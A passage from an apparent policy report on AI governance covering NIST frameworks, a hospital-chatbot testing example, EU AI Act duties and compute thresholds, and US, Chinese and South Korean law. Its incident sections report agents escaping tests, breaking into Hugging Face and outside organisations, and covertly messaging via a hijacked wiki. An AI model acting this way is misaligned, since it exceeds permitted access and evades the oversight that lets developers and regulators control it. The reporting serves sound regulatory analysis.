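The Authority followed this with a framework for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before using it, make particular people accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its life, and give users the information and training they need. For example, a hospital might let an agent propose a follow-up appointment but require a member of staff to approve any change to a prescription. *Agentic AI Governance Frameworks 2026* (giovannicoletta, 2026), an overview on HackerNoon, lists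 erroneous actions, bias, security breaches and disruption to other systems among the main risks that such frameworks address.

The United States began similar work soon afterwards. In February 2026, NIST started its AI Agent Standards Initiative to help industry write standards, support open protocols for communication between agents, and fund research on security and identity. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026) describes older approaches to governance as "brittle" when organisations apply them to agents. Schlenoff, who heads the NIST division responsible for AI standards, reported in mid-2026 that no consensus standards for agents existed yet.

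Other computer systems have to identify an AI agent to check what it is allowed to do. If a hospital's agent requests a change to a patient's prescription, the pharmacy's system has to verify which agent sent the request, who authorised the agent and whether that permission covers prescriptions. If the agent hands the task to a second agent, the pharmacy's system also has to check whether the permission passes with it. NIST published a concept paper on these problems in February and received more than 600 emails in response. Many respondents wanted NIST to build on existing protocols, and NIST plans to produce a practical guide with example designs.

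Other groups have published advice in the meantime. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes a 67-page companion to the Berkeley profile. The companion covers agents that make decisions independently and pursue their own goals. Two US security agencies, CISA and the NSA, issued guidance on 30 April 2026 that sorts agent risks into five categories, according to Openlayer's *Agentic AI Risk* (2026).

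### A health chatbot that states falsehoods

Imagine that a patient who takes a blood thinner asks the hospital's discharge chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe. The chatbot replies, in clear and friendly language, that the two drugs go well together. In fact the combination increases the risk of serious bleeding. NIST explains that such errors are a natural result of how language models work, because the models predict likely words and a likely sentence can be false. The developer of the underlying model could use the four functions like this:

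- Govern: before it finishes training the model, the developer decides what rate of false medical answers would prevent a release, and who has the authority to stop it.
- Map: it can't predict every product, but it can foresee that people will ask about their health. Following the Berkeley profile, it gives builders examples of questions that exceed the model's knowledge.
- Measure: it asks medical questions with known answers, checks whether the studies the model cites exist, and includes questions about invented drugs to see whether the model plays along. It doesn't treat a pass in a medical licensing exam as proof of reliability, because NIST warns that tests designed for humans do not provide this.
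- Manage: it trains the model to express uncertainty, releases it to a few customers first, tells them about the remaining weaknesses and continues to collect reports of errors.

The hospital has less control over the model but knows much more about its patients. Under the govern function, it puts a senior clinician in charge and negotiates a contract that requires the supplier to report serious incidents and changes to the model. It also keeps a nurse available by telephone in case the chatbot fails.

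Under the map function, the hospital first considers whether it needs a chatbot, as NIST advises. If it goes ahead, it might restrict the chatbot to the patient's discharge letter and approved leaflets, and refer all questions about combining drugs to a pharmacist.

The measure function then requires the hospital to turn its concerns into a test. Suppose it will accept at most one dangerous answer in 1,000, and its staff find none in 500 realistic conversations. This sounds reassuring, but if the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no dangerous answers in *n* independent conversations is:

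(1 − p)ⁿ

If the chatbot gave a dangerous answer in three of every 1,000 conversations, three times the limit, a test of 500 conversations would still have about a 22% chance (0.997⁵⁰⁰) of finding none. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 conversations without a dangerous answer. Those conversations would also have to resemble real ones, including questions from frightened patients and from people who write in a second language.

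Under the Manage function, the hospital decides in advance what would make it switch the chatbot off. It records near misses as well as harm, tells affected patients about mistakes, and repeats the test when the supplier changes the model.

### Can an organisation approve itself?

A less careful hospital could accept one dangerous answer in 100, run 300 tests without a dangerous answer and reach the same 95% confidence. It could truthfully say it had followed NIST's framework. The main objection to frameworks without fixed thresholds is that the organisation that wants to use a system also chooses the limit, runs the test and announces the result.

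NIST states that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear, and that using the framework will not by itself create the right incentives. Its advice to stop when risks become unacceptable has little force if the company making the decision would lose money by stopping. In Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, members of the Berkeley team call for mandatory standards for developers of foundation models, including criteria for unacceptable risk. They also want regulators to have the power and money to enforce these standards.

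Many companies prefer the flexibility. Schlenoff quotes the industrial company Schneider Electric, which told the White House in 2025 that assessing their own risks lets organisations manage them appropriately for their "unique use cases". The argument is sound within limits, though the company has an obvious interest in making it. A limit of one serious error in 1,000 may suit a discharge chatbot but be needlessly strict for a tool that suggests recipes and far too lax for one that controls an insulin pump. NIST still tells organisations to follow the existing rules of their sector and profession, and to define a reasonable tolerance of their own only where there are none.

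Fixed thresholds can also make a system seem safer than it is. Raza and colleagues propose an evaluation in which any agent that takes unsafe actions at a rate of 20% or more receives the lowest possible safety score, however well it does otherwise. A developer can't argue for an exception. But an agent with a rate of 19% would avoid that automatic score, and no hospital should let such an agent handle prescriptions. Raza and colleagues also say that their framework still needs testing in real settings.

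The case for letting organizations set their own risk limits is strongest for risks that depend on how people use a model. For example, only a hospital can judge how an error would harm its patients. The case is much weaker for dangers that are similar in every product, such as help with building a weapon. Differences in legitimate use don't justify two developers setting different limits on these dangers, and the people at risk have no say in either decision. A common minimum would still let hospitals set stricter limits of their own.

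Outside scrutiny would help even without common thresholds. A developer could publish its own threshold before testing begins and let someone else run the tests, which would make it harder to adjust the threshold to fit the result. NIST suggests independent evaluations in proportion to the risk, and recommends that participants in exercises such as red-teaming not have helped develop the same model. These suggestions are also voluntary, so the companies that most need an outside check can decline it.

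## What does EU law require of providers of general-purpose models?

The EU's AI Act sets binding basic duties for all providers of general-purpose models and adds more for providers of the most advanced ones. It also applies to companies based outside the EU if they place a model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app.

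### Duties for every provider

The European Commission describes four main duties:

- Technical documentation: the provider records how it designed, trained and tested the model, what data it used, and how much computing power and energy the training took. It must give these records to the AI Office on request.
- Information for downstream builders: the provider explains what the model is meant to do, how to connect it to other software, and where the training data came from. It can't wait for builders to ask.
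- A copyright policy: the provider finds and respects notices from copyright owners who don't want developers to train on their work.
- A public summary of the training content, detailed enough to be useful.

Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Under the Commission's template for the public summary, providers name large public datasets and the most heavily used web domains, but do not have to list individual works. A novelist might learn that a developer had copied a particular website, but not whether the copy included her book.

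### Duties for the most advanced models

Providers of models with systemic risk have four more duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on. Unlike the basic duties, which are mostly about information, these also require the provider to act on what it learns about the model.

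A general-purpose model normally enters the systemic-risk category when its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the compute threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, the provider can argue that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk, for example because it lacks the abilities of the leading models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) gives benchmark results and scaling laws (formulas that predict performance from compute) as examples of suitable evidence. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the provider can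 ask for a reassessment after six months.

### Two models compared

The formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × training tokens, shows which duties a model is likely to bring. Suppose one developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Another developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on the same amount of text:

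6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Both are far above 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's rough criterion for a general-purpose model. A model with only one billion parameters would reach that figure after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A model that exceeds it but only transcribes speech doesn't count, while one below it may still count if it can do many different tasks well.

The 70-billion-parameter model uses about 63% of the compute that triggers the presumption of systemic risk, and the larger one 3.6 times as much. Their duties therefore differ:

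| | 70 billion parameters | 70 billion, open source | 400 billion, open source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for builders | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
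| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The formula can underestimate the total, because developers also have to count some computing outside the main training run. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, this includes computing used to generate synthetic training data, even if the developer discards the data. It does not include computing used to run failed experiments, evaluate models or generate synthetic data that anyone can download.

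Suppose the first developer had used a 400-billion-parameter model to write 5 trillion tokens of private training material. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this would add:

2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The total would be 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold, although the finished model would still have 70 billion parameters. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure if the developer documents its assumptions. A developer close to the threshold could therefore be unsure whether its model exceeds it.

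### What counts as open source

To qualify for the open-source exemption in the table, a developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information about how to use it. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, so a licence limited to researchers or to companies below a certain size would not qualify. The developer may require credit and, within limits, restrict dangerous uses.

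A provider that wants the open-source exemption also can't charge for the model. It may sell optional support, but it can't offer the model free to universities while charging businesses. The EU reasons that publishing a model already provides much of the transparency the documents are meant to provide. This makes sense for the architecture, which anyone can inspect, but less for the training data, which the weights don't reveal.

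### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

A downstream modifier becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For the smaller model in the example, a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and for the larger one it is 1.2 × 10²⁵. In both cases, a company that adjusted all the parameters would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens.

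According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a modifier that can't know or estimate the original model's training compute should use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model. The
 second figure is 63 times lower than the limit for our 70-billion-parameter model. If a developer keeps its training details secret, its customers may therefore become providers after using less compute.

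A new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the new provider takes on all the systemic-risk duties. In 2025, the AI Office assumed that no existing modification was large enough for this to happen, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The one-third test spares thousands of small companies a great deal of paperwork. Its weakness is that a short, inexpensive training run, using a tiny fraction of the original compute, can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests and might make it much more dangerous. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could argue that such a change significantly alters the systemic risk regardless of the compute used, but a modifier who read only the one-third threshold would not expect this.

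### Is compute a good measure of risk?

The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers can apply it early. They have to reserve chips months ahead, so they know before training ends whether a model will exceed the threshold. They can test for dangerous abilities only once they have a model, and a developer that has already spent heavily on training has a strong reason to hope for a good result. The threshold also applies equally to all developers.

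One objection to the compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 9 × 10²⁴ two years later. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model that would not be presumed to pose systemic risk. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when changes in technology make it necessary.

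It is less clear whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. Better training methods make smaller models more capable, which is a reason to lower it. But the law defines this category by comparison with the most advanced models, and those keep getting larger, which is a reason to raise it. If the threshold rises with them, the duties could lapse for older models that are just as dangerous as when they were released, such as a model that can help someone build a weapon.

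Compute is also a poor guide to what happens after training. A company can give a modest model better tools, let it work on a problem for longer, or offer it to hundreds of millions of people. The European Commission accepts that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach or the software built around them. It can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, and its Scientific Panel of independent experts can raise an alert, but only after someone has noticed the danger.

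The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold can also cover models that are far from the frontier, and more developers will cross it with such models as computing gets cheaper. They can contest the presumption, but they must comply while they wait for a decision, which is harder for a small company than for Google.

According to the Act's preamble (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, abilities and systemic risk. Compute probably predicts generality and abilities better than systemic risk, which also depends on safeguards and on who uses the model. That is tolerable as long as the threshold only determines who has to carry out a risk assessment. It would be a mistake to treat a figure just below the threshold, such as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as evidence that a model is safe.

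### The Code of Practice

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives few details. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, adds detail in three chapters.

The transparency chapter contains a form for the technical documentation and the information owed to downstream builders. Signatories to the copyright chapter promise not to bypass paywalls when they collect data from the web, to obey the instructions websites give automated programs, and to take steps against outputs that reproduce copyrighted works. They also name a contact for complaints from copyright owners. Both chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models.

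The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. It is the longest of the three, and the closest the EU has to a detailed procedure for deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would follow it roughly like this:

1. Framework. Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, the developer adopts a document that explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks and who is responsible for the work.
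2. Risks. It always considers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also looks for others, such as threats to fundamental rights, and describes how each could lead to harm.
3. Risk tiers. For each danger it defines measurable levels, usually in terms of what the model can do. At least one has to be a level that the model has not reached. It explains which levels it would accept, and with what safeguards.
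4. Evaluation. It tests the model at chosen points during development and more fully before release. The testers try to bring out the model's full abilities, as a determined attacker would. Outside evaluators normally take part, with exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator.
5. Release decision. It compares the results with its tiers, leaves a margin for error, and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.
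6. Model report. It sends the AI Office an account of the tests and the reasons for its decision.
7. Incident reports. After release it watches for serious incidents and reports them by fixed deadlines.

For cyberattacks, the developer might define a first tier for models that can explain known attacks, a second for models that can break into a poorly defended network, and a third for models that can break into a well-defended network without help. The developer might release a second-tier model only to customers whose identity it has checked, and withhold a third-tier model until better safeguards are in place.

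According to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the safety organisation Apollo Research, the release decision also applies to developing and using a model. Signatories promise to proceed with either, as with selling the model, only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. The model report must also describe how the company uses the model to develop or oversee other models, and the Code treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk.

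The developer still defines the tiers and decides which to accept, as it would under NIST's framework or the Berkeley profile. However, it must show its reasoning to the AI Office, which can ask for more evidence, test the model and require changes. This makes very lenient tiers harder to defend, though the AI Office may struggle to reject a tier when there is no common standard to compare it with. Standards for outside evaluators are also unsettled, as the European Commission is still working with experts on how qualified and independent they must be.

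### Reporting incidents

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code gives its signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The first report can be incomplete. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file.

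The deadlines fall short when outsiders can't check whether a provider met them, as in one early case. In spring 2026, agents run by OpenAI took over a disused German wiki and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI confirmed this in September and sent the Commission a report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether the delay was undue.

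Nobody had demonstrated measurable harm, so it was unclear which deadline applied, if any. Yet unintended model behavior may be the most useful early warning a regulator could receive. Reporting also depends on the company noticing the behavior, and in this case outside researchers discovered the wiki, not OpenAI or the AI Office.

### Who signed, and what they get

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the full Code. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok (Soares calls the company X), signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

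The Commission says it will place more trust in providers that sign the Code of Practice, and they may receive lower fines, but signing doesn't bring the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026.

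A company that doesn't sign the Code has to justify its own methods, for example by comparing them with those in the Code, and can expect more requests for information. xAI is in this position for transparency and copyright, and Meta for the whole Code. Refusing may still be reasonable for a company that has good methods of its own, or that would rather argue about the Act in court than accept the Code's interpretation of it. How much signing helps in practice depends on how differently the AI Office treats companies that sign and those that don't.

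### How the AI Office can enforce the rules

The postponement of the rules for high-risk systems did not delay the AI Office's enforcement powers, which also took effect on 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the powers form a sequence:

- The AI Office can demand documents and information.
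- If these are not enough, or the Scientific Panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model and its source code.
- If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to comply, add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum is €15 million, since 3% would be only €600,000, and a fine that large could put it out of business. The Commission can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information or refusing to take corrective measures.

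The AI Office prefers to talk to developers before using its formal powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice". If a provider offers during a formal dialogue to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

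There is a good case for this approach, because developers know their models better than any regulator does, and a company that expects a fine for every admission will admit less. But when the dialogue is private, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the regulator is being patient or is reluctant to act. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years".

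Staffing is another constraint. The AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission had proposed adding 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people just for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office can rely partly on others to report problems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel for employees who want to report violations, and another for companies that build on someone else's model. A firm could use the second if it never received proper documentation for the model inside its chatbot.

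### The first test

Two incidents during AI testing in the summer of 2026 gave the AI Office its first difficult case. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not name the two companies. Virkkunen said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world,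 according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Some of these questions may therefore be routine supervision.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies on 6 December 2026. People who spoke to Bloomberg said formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission had not found that either company had broken the law.

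### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into use. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service because it escaped.

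The ordinary meaning of the words supports this argument. A company places a product on the market by making it available to others, and nobody at OpenAI decided to make an agent available to Hugging Face. There is also a practical reason for the exemption. Developers should look for dangerous behaviour in a laboratory, and they might look less hard if each discovery led to an investigation.

A Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the AI Office won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, and the Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why a regulator would want to step in, but the official's argument relies on what happened after the company used the model, while the exemption depends on the use itself.

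A narrower argument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out. An agent on the open internet is in real-world conditions, but the developers intended a test in a closed environment. A court would have to decide whether their intention or the actual conditions matter more.

Pistillo examines a different route, based on how a company uses its unreleased models. The Act also applies when a provider puts a system into service for its own use in the EU. If a developer let its engineers in Dublin use an unreleased model as a coding assistant, the system containing it would arguably be in service, and the law would treat the model as if it were on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) allows an exception for purely internal uses that affect nobody's rights, but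 not for models with systemic risk.

This route would bring many of the most capable models under the Act before their release. It would be harder to use against a company whose staff work with the model only in California, or one that has only tested it. Pistillo thinks that the Act does not cover tests before internal use, and that whether it covers internal use itself is an open question. California's law, by contrast, explicitly mentions internal use.

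A separate exemption covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo doubts that it would protect a developer whose models help to build its next commercial product. He compares it with EU chemicals law, which also distinguishes scientific research from product development. Under that law, scientific research means work on small quantities under controlled conditions, with measures to limit people's exposure. If a court applied the same standard to AI, a laboratory would struggle to call a test controlled after its agent had reached the internet. But the chemicals law doesn't govern AI, so a court could ignore the comparison.

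The Commission's strongest case may rest on the duties attached to models that a company sells. The Commission's guidelines apply those duties from the start of the main training run, and signatories to the Code commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life. If a model escaped during testing and the company later released it in the EU, the AI Office could reasonably ask whether the company had properly assessed the risks beforehand. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

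That argument is much weaker for a model that never reaches the market. OpenAI said an unreleased internal research model was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

On balance, Scannell's reading fits the text better when a model is only being tested and nobody uses or sells it, while the Commission has a stronger case once a company uses the model in the EU or prepares it for sale there. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question. If Scannell is right, a developer could carry out its most dangerous experiments outside the Act as long as it kept the model to itself. Under the official's position, the Act would cover some of those developers, but only after an agent had escaped, which is too late to require a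 more secure test environment.

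## What do laws in the United States, China and South Korea require?

California, New York, China and South Korea all have binding rules for foundation models, but they regulate different things. The two American states require the largest developers to publish and follow safety procedures. China sets numerical pass marks for public chatbots' answers. South Korea requires labels on AI-generated content and adds safety duties for very large models.

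### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, which used 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would face the EU's strictest duties for models but none under SB 53.

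Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue (counted together with affiliated companies) exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must:

- publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including the capability thresholds they use, their cybersecurity and their use of outside assessors
- publish a report with each new model that summarises their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part
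- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about them

Smaller companies that train such models must report incidents and publish a shorter report. No covered company may punish its safety staff for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If a dismissed staff member sues and shows that speaking up contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

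The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A hospital chatbot that gave hundreds of patients wrong advice about blood thinners, one at a time, would fall outside this definition.

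California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including when the developer breaks its own framework. This makes a company's published promises enforceable, but the company still decides what to promise. Suppose a developer's framework rules out releasing any model that can break into more than 20 of 100 test networks. Releasing a model that broke into 30 would violate the law, but probably not if the developer first raised the limit to 40 and published the change and a justification within 30 days. A violation would be even harder to show if the framework never set a number.

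An earlier version of the bill was stricter. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators responded to the bill's opponents by dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small for companies of this size. It is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, though fines for several violations would add up.

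SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody was hurt when the OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, so a developer could reasonably argue that it did not have to report such an event to California.

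### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature agreed to rewrite it, and Hochul signed the new version on 27 March 2026.

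The rewritten law copies much of SB 53. The thresholds for compute and revenue are the same, and the law firm behind Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The main differences in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* are:

- Speed: developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when they know of it or have good reason to believe it happened.
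- Registration: large developers must file a statement naming their main owners, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the regulator's costs.
- Penalties: the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The regulator can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing registration.
- Rule-making: the regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can add reporting and publication requirements without a new law.

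The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules like California's. It also uses California's narrow definition of an incident, so New York will receive reports of the same few events sooner than California does. As in California, the attorney general's penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents.

New York has begun preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened the registration portal on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement unit that was still hiring (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Governor Hochul has said that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch".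 The Act's rule-making clause gives only extra reporting and publication as examples, so requiring a kill switch might need new legislation. Illinois will follow with its own law, SB 315, in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*).

### Attempts to override state law

The Trump administration and some members of Congress want a single national standard to replace state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) describes what the administration tried next. An executive order in December 2025 set up a process for identifying state laws to challenge and tied it to federal grants. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a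 state law, and in March the administration asked Congress to override some state AI laws.

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft released on 4 June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would prevent states, for three years, from "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still apply general laws, such as those on fraud, and regulate what happens once a model is in use.

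The draft would probably override SB 53's rules on how a developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release, because it treats that decision as part of development. SB 53's incident reporting requirements might remain in force where they concern models already in use. A court would have to separate the two sets of requirements, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law overrides it.

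In return, the draft would give large developers stricter duties than either state does:

- An outside auditor with a federal licence would examine each developer at least twice a year, with access to its staff, systems and unredacted records.
- The auditor would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, as well as whether it follows its own framework.
- Theft of weights, loss of control or a failure of safeguards would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.
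- Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a month-long breach could cost $30 million.

These provisions would fix several of SB 53's weaknesses. For example, developers would probably have to report an agent's escape from a test if its model was large enough. But the auditor would apply a loose standard, under which safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A model with very large expected benefits could pass despite a substantial risk of disaster, and the people exposed to that risk might not be the ones who benefit. The developer would also choose its auditor, much as developers choose notified bodies in the EU, although the draft requires auditors to show that they are independent of the AI industry.

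Another problem is that the override would begin as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. All of these provisions would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. The public could therefore lose some state protections immediately and be sure of the federal replacements for only two years.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that in July, members of both parties introduced a separate House bill with audits and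 transparency reports drawn from the draft. By September, it was competing with dozens of other AI bills in the two chambers, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026).

Congress had still not passed an override when New York announced its enforcement unit in November. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

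The best argument for a national standard is that a developer can't build a different model for each of fifty states. This argument is weaker for frontier safety rules, because New York copied California's and a developer can publish nearly the same framework for both states. It would become stronger if other states wrote conflicting rules.

### China's rules for public services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Unlike California's law, they have no compute threshold. They apply when an organisation offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, so they cover a small public chatbot but not a huge model used only inside a laboratory.

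Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, protect personal information, act against discrimination and improve the accuracy of their output. They must also uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity, among other things. If a service produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

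A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also has to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In practice, this gives the regulator control over whether most chatbots can be offered to the public. Officials can inspect a service and demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms.

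The measures refer mainly to other laws for penalties. Under China's data protection law, for instance, a serious violation can carry a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Where no other law applies, the authorities can issue a warning, order corrections and suspend the service. They can also have a foreign service blocked.

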